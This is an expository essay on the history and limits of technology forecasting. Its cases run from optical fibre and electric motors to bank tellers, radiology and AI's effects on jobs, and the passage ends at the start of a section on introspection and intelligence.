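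Corning Glass Works had a head start because it already made fused silica, a very pure glass it had developed to withstand heat. In 1970 its researchers drew a fibre that lost 17 dB per kilometre. They reduced the loss to 4 dB by 1972, and by 1979 the best fibres lost only 0.2 dB, low enough for light to travel 100 kilometres before fading to 1 percent. Police in Dorset, England, received the first commercial system in 1973, after lightning had destroyed a copper cable, according to Optical Fibre History's *A few Key dates*.

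According to a history published by the optics society Optica, Bell expected to bury millimetre-wave pipes in the 1970s and to follow them decades later with pipes for light. It gave up the light pipes in 1972 and the millimetre-wave pipes in 1975, before either had gone into commercial service. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic optical-fibre cable, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000, and those of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

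Rosenberg argues that inventions often prompt a search for the complementary inventions they need. The laser, for example, gave people a reason to purify glass. A missing complementary invention is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a technology, but we can't tell from this pattern how long the search will take. Cheap electricity in the 1880s led almost at once to new ways of making aluminium, whereas factories took about forty years to reorganise around the electric motor.

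### New technologies as additions to old ones

In the 1830s and 1840s people expected railways to serve as feeders to the canals, running where the ground was too steep or dry for a canal. Guglielmo Marconi likewise meant radio for places that a telegraph wire could not reach, chiefly ships. As late as 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company described the wireless telephone as mainly an extension of the wire system.

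Rosenberg's explanation is that railways and radio were new systems, and it is extremely hard to imagine a whole system before it exists. People think of the old system and look for gaps in it. This works quite well for predicting the first customers, since ships did need radio, but it fails once the new technology is good enough to do the old one's main job.

In *Asking the wrong questions*, Evans found the same habit in two later forecasts. In 1964 RAND asked a panel of experts what automation would bring. They discussed a machine that would deliver a facsimile of the newspaper to people's homes, perhaps by 2020, but did not mention general-purpose computers, the internet or mobile phones. A 1990 report on the telephone business correctly predicted that home computers would exchange data across national borders. It concluded that international telephone calls would increase, and considered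 how national telephone monopolies should charge one another for them. Most of its facts were right, but its forecast was about the telephone network, and the internet now carries telephone calls.

### Uses in other fields

British inventors of the eighteenth century built steam engines to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded the engine only as a pump. Improvements later made it suitable for uses the inventors had not set out to serve, first in textile factories and iron mills, then in railways and ships. Before the Civil War, Americans used steam more for transport than for manufacturing. Later in the nineteenth century, steam engines generated electricity, which powered machines that steam could not drive directly and eventually made the steam engine obsolete.

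The people who understand an invention best may struggle to foresee these later uses because they know its first purpose so well. Howard Aiken, a pioneer of computing at Harvard, built machines to solve differential equations. In 1956 he said it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if the same logic turned out to suit a department store's billing. Companies were soon doing their billing on computers. The same logic suited both jobs because both consist of following instructions on numbers.

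Medicine has many such cases, because doctors can try an approved drug on patients with other conditions. They first used beta blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than twenty disorders, including high blood pressure and bleeding in the gut. Some uses also become possible only after another technology arrives. Airlines save fuel by using computers to plot routes around the jet streams, which they could not do until weather satellites tracked the winds. Rosenberg estimated that this probably saved well over a billion dollars a year.

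He suggests defining a major innovation by its capacity to prompt further inventions and investments, which is close to what economists mean by a general-purpose technology. If he is right, the inventions that matter most are also the hardest to forecast, because most of their effect comes from work that others have yet to do.

### Marconi, Sarnoff and the listeners

Someone also has to notice that people would want what the invention can do. Marconi expected radio's customers to be navies, newspapers and steamship companies, which wanted to send private messages from one point to another, so it was a drawback that anyone with a receiver could listen in. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, saw those listeners as a potential audience. He imagined radio bringing news and music into every household, and after the First World War he led the Radio Corporation of America as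 it built a business on that idea. Another future leader of the broadcasting industry could at first think of only one regular use for radio broadcasts, the Sunday sermon.

Rosenberg took Sarnoff's part of the story from a biography, and historians have disputed how early Sarnoff had the idea. Sarnoff also wasn't the first to think of sending entertainment into people's homes. From 1893, a company in Budapest read the news and played music to subscribers over telephone wires. Anyone who thought about radio could have thought of using it to reach an audience, but most of the people who thought about radio were in the business of sending messages.

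Seeing the need for a product is not always enough. American firms built the first video recorders for television stations, and some of their engineers saw that households would be a far larger market, but RCA and Ampex gave up. Matsushita and Sony made thousands of small improvements because their manufacturing experience had convinced them that they could lower the price and fit more on a tape. They forecast demand much as their American rivals did, but they forecast cost better.

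### Sailing ships

Rosenberg's last difficulty is that the technology a new one is supposed to replace may keep improving. He wrote that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after iron steamships had appeared. Shipbuilders designed faster hulls with more room for cargo, and new machinery on deck cut the crew by two-thirds. Other writers turned this into a general rule, the "sailing ship effect", which holds that a threatened industry innovates harder.

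Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, reviewed the maritime history and quantitative evidence and found no such effect in the case that gave the rule its name. Rosenberg had allowed that the timing might be coincidence.

A forecaster who drops the rule can still make the weaker claim that old technologies often keep improving, whatever the reason. For instance, telephone engineers found a way to send 24 conversations down a pair of wires that had carried one. A new technology has to beat the old one as it will be in ten years, and it may also have to beat something newer than itself. Communication satellites had excellent prospects until they lost much of their business to fibre cables in the 1980s.

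### Uncertainty and ignorance

An insurer does not know which houses will burn down next year but has a good idea how many will. Economists often treat a new technology in the same way, as a gamble with roughly known odds. Rosenberg argues that for the eventual uses of the laser or the computer, "ignorance" is a better word than "uncertainty". By ignorance he means that the people deciding have no probability distribution that is even slightly informative. (The economist Frank Knight had earlier used "risk" for cases with known odds and "uncertainty" for cases without them, so Rosenberg's ignorance is close to Knight's uncertainty.)

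The laser gives an example of each. Suppose someone had asked in 1966 whether engineers would make a fibre with a loss below 20 dB per kilometre by 1975. Kao was uncertain, but he could reason from the physical limit, the chemistry of impurities and the number of laboratories interested. Now suppose someone had asked in 1960 what people would be using lasers for in the 1990s. A forecaster would have needed a list of candidates before giving odds, and no sensible list would have included the compact disc. The forecaster could have reserved a share of the probability for uses that nobody had thought of, but nothing known in 1960 showed whether that share should be a tenth or nine-tenths.

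Rosenberg adds that a forecaster who knew the probability of each development would still need to know how the developments depend on one another. If a practical laser and a clear fibre each have a probability of 0.5, the probability of getting both is 0.25 if they are independent. It could be as high as 0.5 if the two always occur together, or as low as zero if they never do. The laser and the fibre were not independent, because progress with lasers was the reason people worked on fibres, but nobody at the time could have put a number on that link.

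He therefore advised governments to fund a range of approaches and decide in stages. He criticised postwar American energy policy for concentrating on nuclear power and neglecting the alternatives.

### Chosen cases

Rosenberg himself calls this evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately picked many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. In a reply published with Rosenberg's paper, the economist Luc Soete doubted that this was enough. Historians may write most about the technologies whose effects surprised everyone, and a collection of famous examples would then be full of surprises even if technology is generally predictable. Soete wanted someone to list major technologies by a stated rule and count how many had surprised people. He also pointed out that fields differ. Drug research proceeds largely by trial and error, while chip designers follow a fairly steady path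 towards smaller parts.

The objection is sound, because Rosenberg's cases, which explain how people go wrong, cannot establish how often they do. The scored samples of forecasts are a better guide to the error rate, and forecasters in those samples were right about a fair share of inventions.

A 1937 report for President Roosevelt comes closer to what Soete wanted, because its predictions were on record beforehand. In it, a group of leading American scientists and engineers predicted which technical fields would matter most over the next 25 years. Townes (1993) checked their predictions in *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*. They were right about plant breeding, and reasonably right about synthetic rubber and more efficient electrical machinery. They left out antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, the transistor, the computer and the laser. Townes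 chose these omissions with hindsight, so his check doesn't measure the report's overall accuracy either. But anyone's list of the important technologies of those 25 years would include several of them.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some of this failure is unavoidable as a matter of logic. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) is his attack on the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist could predict its course. The core of his argument has two premises and a conclusion:

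1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history by such methods.

Few people would dispute the first premise. To support the second, Popper argued that nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. If a scientist could work out now, with good reasons, a theory that others will reach in ten years, that scientist would already have discovered it. Popper thought the same was true of any calculating machine used to predict its own future results, because the answer would always come too late to be a prediction. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with the wheel. Anyone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have had to explain what a wheel was, and so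 would have invented it.

This holds for the wheel because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it. It holds much less well for the glass fibre, because Kao and Hockham forecast its performance in 1966 without knowing how to make it. They specified what the fibre had to do, how pure the glass had to be and roughly what loss to expect. Within four years, Corning achieved that performance by building up the glass from vapour and adding titanium to the core.

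Predictions of rates and costs can avoid Popper's objection in the same way. An engineer can expect chips to keep getting cheaper without knowing which inventions will make them so. Popper's answer was that a trend is not a law, and may last for centuries and then stop within a decade. That is a good reason to hold such forecasts with less than full confidence, but it does not make them impossible. Records of past cost trends can show whether they have worked.

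Forecasters can also predict broad directions. The panel of 1937 was right about plant breeding without knowing which varieties the breeders would produce. Popper's argument excuses only some of what the panel missed. It covers nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and his colleagues discovered the following year. But other people already knew about penicillin and rockets. Alexander Fleming had done his work on penicillin about eight years before the report, and engineers at the California Institute of Technology were already developing rockets, though they kept quiet about it because science fiction had made the subject disreputable.

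Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions. His conclusion applies to history only to the extent that history depends on new knowledge, which varies with the question. Whether light travelled through glass or a hollow pipe made little difference to the price of a call from London to New York, provided one of them worked, but it mattered a great deal to a company about to bury hundreds of miles of pipe.

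### Uses that people saw early

Several people foresaw the laser's most important use before a laser existed, although it is one of Rosenberg's main examples of an invention whose uses nobody foresaw, and Maiman himself called it "a solution seeking a problem", according to *Let there be laser light* (2018). In November 1957 Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, had a notary stamp a notebook containing his design for a laser. According to Bromberg, his note ended with a list of possible uses, including communication, radar, measuring by interference and, most exciting to him, heating matter until atomic nuclei fused.

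Established physics made this possible. A wave of higher frequency can carry more information, and the frequency of light is about a hundred thousand times that of the microwaves then in use. Engineers had also been moving towards higher frequencies for decades. In *Infrared and Optical Masers*, an article in Bell's own magazine, Schawlow (1960) presented the device as part of a steady drive towards new frequencies that went back to the beginnings of radio. Telephone companies were already spending large sums to carry more calls, so nobody had to imagine a new human need or a new kind of customer.

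The transistor also had an obvious first use, which was to replace the vacuum tubes throughout the telephone network. Rosenberg wrote in a later essay, BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, that Bell had been looking for a replacement because the tubes were hot and unreliable. Townes, who had worked at Bell, remembered the discovery itself as more of an accident, but the first use was obvious either way.

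Forecasters can do fairly well when an invention improves on something people already measure and pay for, but they do badly when the need belongs to a profession they have never dealt with. Townes thought he had foreseen the laser's importance for communications pretty well, but he had not known what a detached retina was, and surgeons also came to use the laser to reattach retinas.

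## How delay and human reactions change the outcome

People who correctly foresee what a technology will be used for can still be wrong about when its effects will arrive and how others will respond to it. Much of the delay comes from having to rebuild factories and offices and change habits to suit the new machine. Customers may then buy more of whatever it has made cheaper, workers may move to other tasks, and some people will change their behavior because of the forecasts.

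### Electric motors in old factories

In 1900, two decades after Thomas Edison patented his light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories. The newsletter Faster, Please takes these figures from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David looked to the history of electric power to explain why companies had been buying computers for decades without much visible gain in productivity.

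In a steam-powered factory, a big engine turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors kept most of this equipment. Under "group drive", a motor turned one section of shaft, which drove several machines. Many owners switched only later to "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why unit drive was so much better. Without overhead shafts to support, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and managers could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise considers the extra output from the same labour and capital more important than the energy saved.

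But owners often needed a new building to get these benefits, and it rarely paid to replace an old one that still worked. Power also had to become cheap, which happened from about 1914 as regional utilities built large stations. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. After three decades of growing by less than 1 percent a year, total-factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

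David and Wright attribute the boom to electricity and a change in the labour market together. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers chose their workers more carefully and kept them longer. To predict the boom in 1900, someone who understood electric motors perfectly would also have had to foresee the war and the new immigration laws.

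The parallel with computers held up for a while. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, a few years after David's article, but slowed again about ten years later, whereas the high growth that began in the 1920s lasted into the 1970s.

### The productivity J-curve

A company spends time and money on reorganising long before it sees a return, and official statistics miss much of this investment. Suppose 100 people make 100 units of a product a year. Their company moves ten of them for a year to redesign the work around new software, and output falls to 90 units. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity because they don't count the new procedures as output. The next year the ten return to production and the company makes 115 units. Statisticians now record a 28 percent rise in productivity, part of which is the return on the investment they didn't count.

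Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the pattern after the shape of this dip and rise. Roughly, true productivity growth exceeds measured growth by

a·g_I − b·g_K

where g_I is the growth rate of the unmeasured investment, g_K is the growth rate of the stock of know-how it has built up, and a and b are their weights relative to output. At first companies have little of this know-how, so b is small and measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off while the stock is large and still growing, and measured growth is too high.

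Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure once they counted know-how related to computers and software. An earlier version of their paper put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. On these figures, the official statistics understated growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. American productivity growth slowed by considerably more than that after 2004, so hidden investment can't explain most of the slowdown. The earlier version also found that AI's effect on the statistics was small but growing.

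The J-curve is easy to misuse because an optimist can cite it whenever productivity disappoints. One would expect weak figures from a technology that will soon raise productivity and also from one that never will. To tell the two apart, an economist needs evidence that companies are investing in new ways of working.

### Amara's law

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had already quoted a similar "modern maxim" in 1965. Ridley says in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that it is unclear when Amara first used the saying or in what context.

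Amara's law holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In *Amara's Law* (Digitopoly, 2026), the economist Shane Greenstein attributes both errors to technologists' habit of thinking about the technology and forgetting the economy around it. In the short run, they overlook obstacles such as purchasing rules and staff routines. For instance, one company's software found cavities in dental X-rays, but dentists wanted coloured overlays to show to patients, many of whom were leaving without treatment. In the long run, technologists overlook the cumulative effect of many small changes. MP3 compression let people send music over the internet, but record companies, phone makers and streaming services took two decades to build a business around it.

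These cases show how the law could be true, but Greenstein doesn't test it. A proper test would need forecasts of how large an effect would be after, say, five and thirty years, for technologies chosen before anyone knew the outcome. Kott and Perconti found very few studies of long-range accuracy, and most of those score whether an invention arrived rather than how large its effect was.

Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* examined surveys of experts in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Those who rated their own expertise highest tended to be too optimistic, partly because they underestimated how hard it is to put a technology into practice and get people to use it.

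Whether the second half of the law seems true depends heavily on which technologies one remembers. The internet fits it well. But in 1967 Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred "very likely" innovations, and more than half had not arrived by 2000, so they had overestimated those even over 33 years. The law also doesn't specify where the short run ends, so someone defending it can keep moving the date. It's a reasonable warning about early enthusiasm, but nobody has shown that it holds regularly.

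### Cash machines and bank tellers

Tellers did not lose their jobs when American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, though it had seemed obvious that they would. *Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains why. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. But because branches had become cheaper to run, banks competed by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers spent less time on cash and more time selling financial products.

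These figures imply a 7 percent fall in the number of tellers, since 13 tellers in each of 1.43 times as many branches is equivalent to 18.6 per original branch, down from 20. Banks opened more branches both because branches had become cheaper and because the government was relaxing its restrictions on where they could open them.

Whether a labour-saving machine raises or lowers employment depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Suppose the machine multiplies each worker's output by k, which engineers can estimate, and the price falls in proportion. If ε is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent cut in price, for small cuts), sales grow by a factor of k^ε. Each unit sold needs only 1/k as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). When output per worker doubles, employment rises by 41 percent if ε is 1.5 and falls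 by 29 percent if ε is 0.5.

Teller employment then fell sharply. In 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, an entry in the American government's careers handbook, put the number of tellers at 560,000 in 2010 and forecast 567,300 by 2020. The 2026 version of the entry gives 339,200 for 2025, 39 percent fewer than in 2010, and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. The bureau's economists had written in 2012 that online and mobile banking would reduce demand for tellers, but they badly underestimated how much.

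In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) argues that the cash machine took over some tasks inside the branch, whereas the smartphone removed most people's reason to go there. The pattern of closures supports his argument. In *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) report that the number of American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by about 20,000. Banks closed the most branches where customers readily move their money for a better interest rate, and those customers also tend to bank by phone.

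Phones probably don't explain the whole decline. There had been 608,000 tellers in 2006, and the number was already falling before most customers had a banking app. The pandemic later sped up branch closures. Even so, people kept saying that cash machines had not reduced teller jobs. Oks quotes US Vice President J. D. Vance as saying that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, which has not been true for years. Someone who predicted in 1975 that machines would replace tellers would have looked wrong in 2005 and largely right by 2025, though not for the reason they expected.

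### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists, according to an economist quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reported that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400. Government economists expect employment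 in radiology to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience for Hinton's 2016 remarks, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read the scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on much else. Hinton now says that he was speaking only of image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

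By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, and some beat radiologists on standard tests. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress), the researcher Deena Mousa explains why this had so little effect on radiologists' employment. Most models looked for one condition in one kind of image, and accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developers had not used. Many malpractice insurers would not cover a diagnosis unless a doctor had reviewed it. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

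Mousa also cites a 2012 study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. As one reader objected, that figure counts meals as part of the day and includes radiologists who operate on patients or teach, so it probably understates how much a typical radiologist reads. The demand for scans may matter more than how radiologists divide their time. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity on CT scans at one Vancouver hospital rose 98 percent within a year. Doctors ordered more scans, and American use of imaging per insured patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, though partly because the population was ageing.

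Doctors' reactions can also cancel out a machine's accuracy. In a 2004 experiment with an early program for detecting cancer on mammograms, breast-screening specialists who used the program found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68 percent without it. The difference was greatest for cancers that the program missed, apparently because the specialists treated a lack of warnings as reassurance. Radiologists were nonetheless using such programs on about 74 percent of American mammograms by 2010, and Medicare had been paying extra for their use since 2001.

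Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a market report by the data company MedScout, which found that payment still decides which imaging tools spread. It also found that hospitals were buying AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists rather than to replace them. Radiologist employment could still fall later, as it did for bank tellers, who were doing well for three decades after the first cash machines. A system that could read every kind of scan, with an insurer willing to cover it, would be a much bigger change than the tools of the past ten years.

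### The 47 percent estimate

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. This was an estimate of what machines could do, though many people took it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, according to whether computer-controlled machines could do all the tasks. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, based on nine requirements such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. They did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost, because that also depends on wages, regulation and politics.

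Total employment in the United States has since grown, from about 145 million jobs in 2012 to 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts another 5.9 million between 2025 and 2035. This growth refutes the popular reading of the estimate but not the estimate itself, since new jobs can replace lost ones and a machine may be able to do a job without being used for it.

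Comparing occupations is more informative. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) studied 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using a later measure of risk similar to Frey and Osborne's. Employment grew by about 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. Judgments about what machines can do therefore seem to help predict which jobs will grow more slowly, though they greatly exaggerate the losses if read as a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne's model gave tellers a 98 percent probability of automation and physicians less than 1 percent.

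### Call centres and young workers

Call centres should be among the first workplaces AI affects, since chatbots can answer many customers. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

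In the Philippines, however, one of the industry's largest centres, the local industry association reports that about 60,000 workers were added in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, November 2026). The association has an interest in good news, and its figure includes outsourced office work other than calls. But jobs there could increase even as the worldwide total falls, because a company that cuts staff at home may send some of the remaining work to a cheaper country. The timing of the decline fits the spread of chatbots, though timing alone can't show that they caused it.

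Studies of whole labour markets have found little overall effect from AI, with a possible exception for people starting their careers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to government records and found that chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll data and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in the technology industry could explain part of this fall. Companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so early losses may not show up in overall employment.

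### Research after the writing gets easier

When one stage of a job becomes faster, work piles up at the next. If half of a research project's time goes into analysis and writing, and the other half into testing, a tool that makes the first half five times faster shortens the project by 40 percent. Even a tool that did the first half instantly would shorten it by only 50 percent.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. These findings rely on scientists' own impressions, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them,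 but a shift toward later stages is plausible.

Some of the extra work falls on other people. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice the monthly number two years earlier. Its volunteer moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. In October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap response to AI. Submissions still rose that month, to 42,152. The limit can't do much if most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month. Someone who forecast in 2020 that computers would help write papers might have expected faster science, but probably not limits on how many papers scientists could post.

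### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about society are often reflexive, meaning that people act on them and so change the chance that they come true. Astronomers, by contrast, can publish the time of an eclipse without affecting it.

Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. From the 1990s, chip companies and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that assumed progress would continue at about that pace. Suppliers of lenses and chemicals knew what chip makers would need and when, and chip makers expected their rivals to keep pace. The forecast therefore helped coordinate the spending that produced the next chips.

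The year 2000 problem shows how people's response to a forecast can make it wrong. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers storing only the last two digits of a year would fail when 1999 ended. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Counting the warning as a failed prediction would penalise the programmers because people acted on it. But some countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, so the warning may also have been exaggerated.

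In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions. Let f(q) be the probability of an event after the forecaster has announced a probability of q. The announcement is accurate if q = f(q). Suppose a warning of disaster prompts precautions, so that f(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q. Without a warning, the chance of disaster is 0.9, but announcing 0.9 reduces it to 0.18. The only accurate announcement is 0.5. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one announcement can be accurate. For example, if depositors will run on a bank only when they expect a run, and always when they do, then "there will be a run" and "there will be no run" are both accurate once announced. This method requires the forecaster to know how people will react.

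Hinton's forecast may have discouraged some students from going into radiology, but rising demand for scans better explains the shortage of radiologists. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Marit Health, a company that publishes data on doctors' pay, claims that the forecast caused the shortage. But its own figures show that applications to train in radiology reached their low point in 2015, a year before Hinton spoke. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology.

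### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments face a dilemma when they try to prevent harm from a technology. While the technology is new, they can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, customers have come to depend on the product, and change has become slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, city planners could have restricted the car easily, but they had little idea of what it would do to cities.

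Collingridge wanted decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, watch for them, and prefer technologies they could later change at a reasonable cost. He recommended this rather than better forecasting, and it is close to Rosenberg's advice to decide in stages.

The main criticism of the dilemma is that it exaggerates how little people know early on, and so excuses those who ignored what they knew. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. By 1925 public-health scientists such as Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson were warning that it would poison the public, so the government knew of the danger while few motorists yet depended on leaded petrol. But the industry had more influence than the scientists. Sales resumed after a brief pause, and the United States did not ban leaded petrol for road cars until 1996.

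The same case also weakens the other side of the dilemma, because refiners and car makers did eventually remove lead from a well-established product, though it took decades, during which the lead damaged many children's brains. Collingridge's argument is best read as describing a tendency for technologies to become better understood and more expensive to change over time. How far it applies depends on the harm. Toxicologists could test lead in 1925, whereas the effect of cars on cities depended on what millions of people would later choose to do.

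### AI as a normal technology

The history of electricity suggests that AI will take decades to change the economy, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology can still be important. They distinguish four steps: improving AI models, building useful products, deciding to use those products, and reorganising companies and laws around them. Better models may arrive every few months, but the later steps depend on how quickly people and institutions change, and they are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will have a small effect on productivity fits this view.

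Others expect AI to speed up its own adoption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that businesses struggle to use early models because someone has to build tools and procedures around them. A later system could join a company as a "drop-in remote worker", using the same email, documents and software as its colleagues. It might also write the connecting software, train the staff and plan the reorganisation, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. Oks, who doubts that mass unemployment is imminent, also expects the gap between capability and economic effect to close faster than it did for electricity, because AI can do things itself.

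People have taken up AI quickly. In a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Only about 20 percent used a personal computer three years after the first IBM PC, and about 30 percent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. This is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than it looks, because people could use AI on phones and computers they already owned. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that how intensively people use AI matters more than how many people use it, and in the same survey people were using generative AI in less than 6 percent of working hours.

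By 2026, some professions were using AI much more heavily. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey used it every day, and the flood of papers at arXiv grew within two years. Factory owners took decades to make a comparable change, but scientists could adopt AI without waiting for new buildings or laws. In radiology, where insurers, regulators and hospitals all have to agree, adoption in 2026 was still slow, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

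The strongest version of the opposing view is about AI systems that can do a whole job, but the surveys of 2025 mostly measured people using chatbots. Agents that can finish a day's work on software are recent. If Aschenbrenner is right, companies that use them should reorganise in months rather than years. This faster change should appear first in work such as programming, where a company can test the result itself and needs no one else's permission. A hospital could use the same agents to plan a reorganisation, but it would still need Medicare to change its payment rules.

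## Why looking inward makes intelligence seem easy to understand

Someone who has never studied metallurgy probably has no theory of why hot steel hardens in cold water, but will have one about what makes a person clever.

Intelligence seems easy to understand partly because everyone constantly experiences thinking and has everyday words for it, such as "remember", "guess" and "understand". A theory in these words sounds complete because listeners fill in the missing parts from their own experience. Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *The Flatland Fallacy* points out that psychologists are examples of what they study, and that a simple explanation can make them feel, like anyone else, that they have understood something complicated.

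People have informal theories of the physical world too. *Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2012) cites extensive research on folk psychology, folk physics and folk biology, and some signs of a folk chemistry of materials. But a smith with a wrong theory of steel makes blades that crack, whereas people can rarely trace a failure to a wrong theory of their own minds. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the example of an insomniac who blames stress. He can always find some stress in his life, and a sleepless night seems to confirm his theory. If he then sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can conclude that the stress had exhausted him.

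### Stockings, detergents and swinging cords

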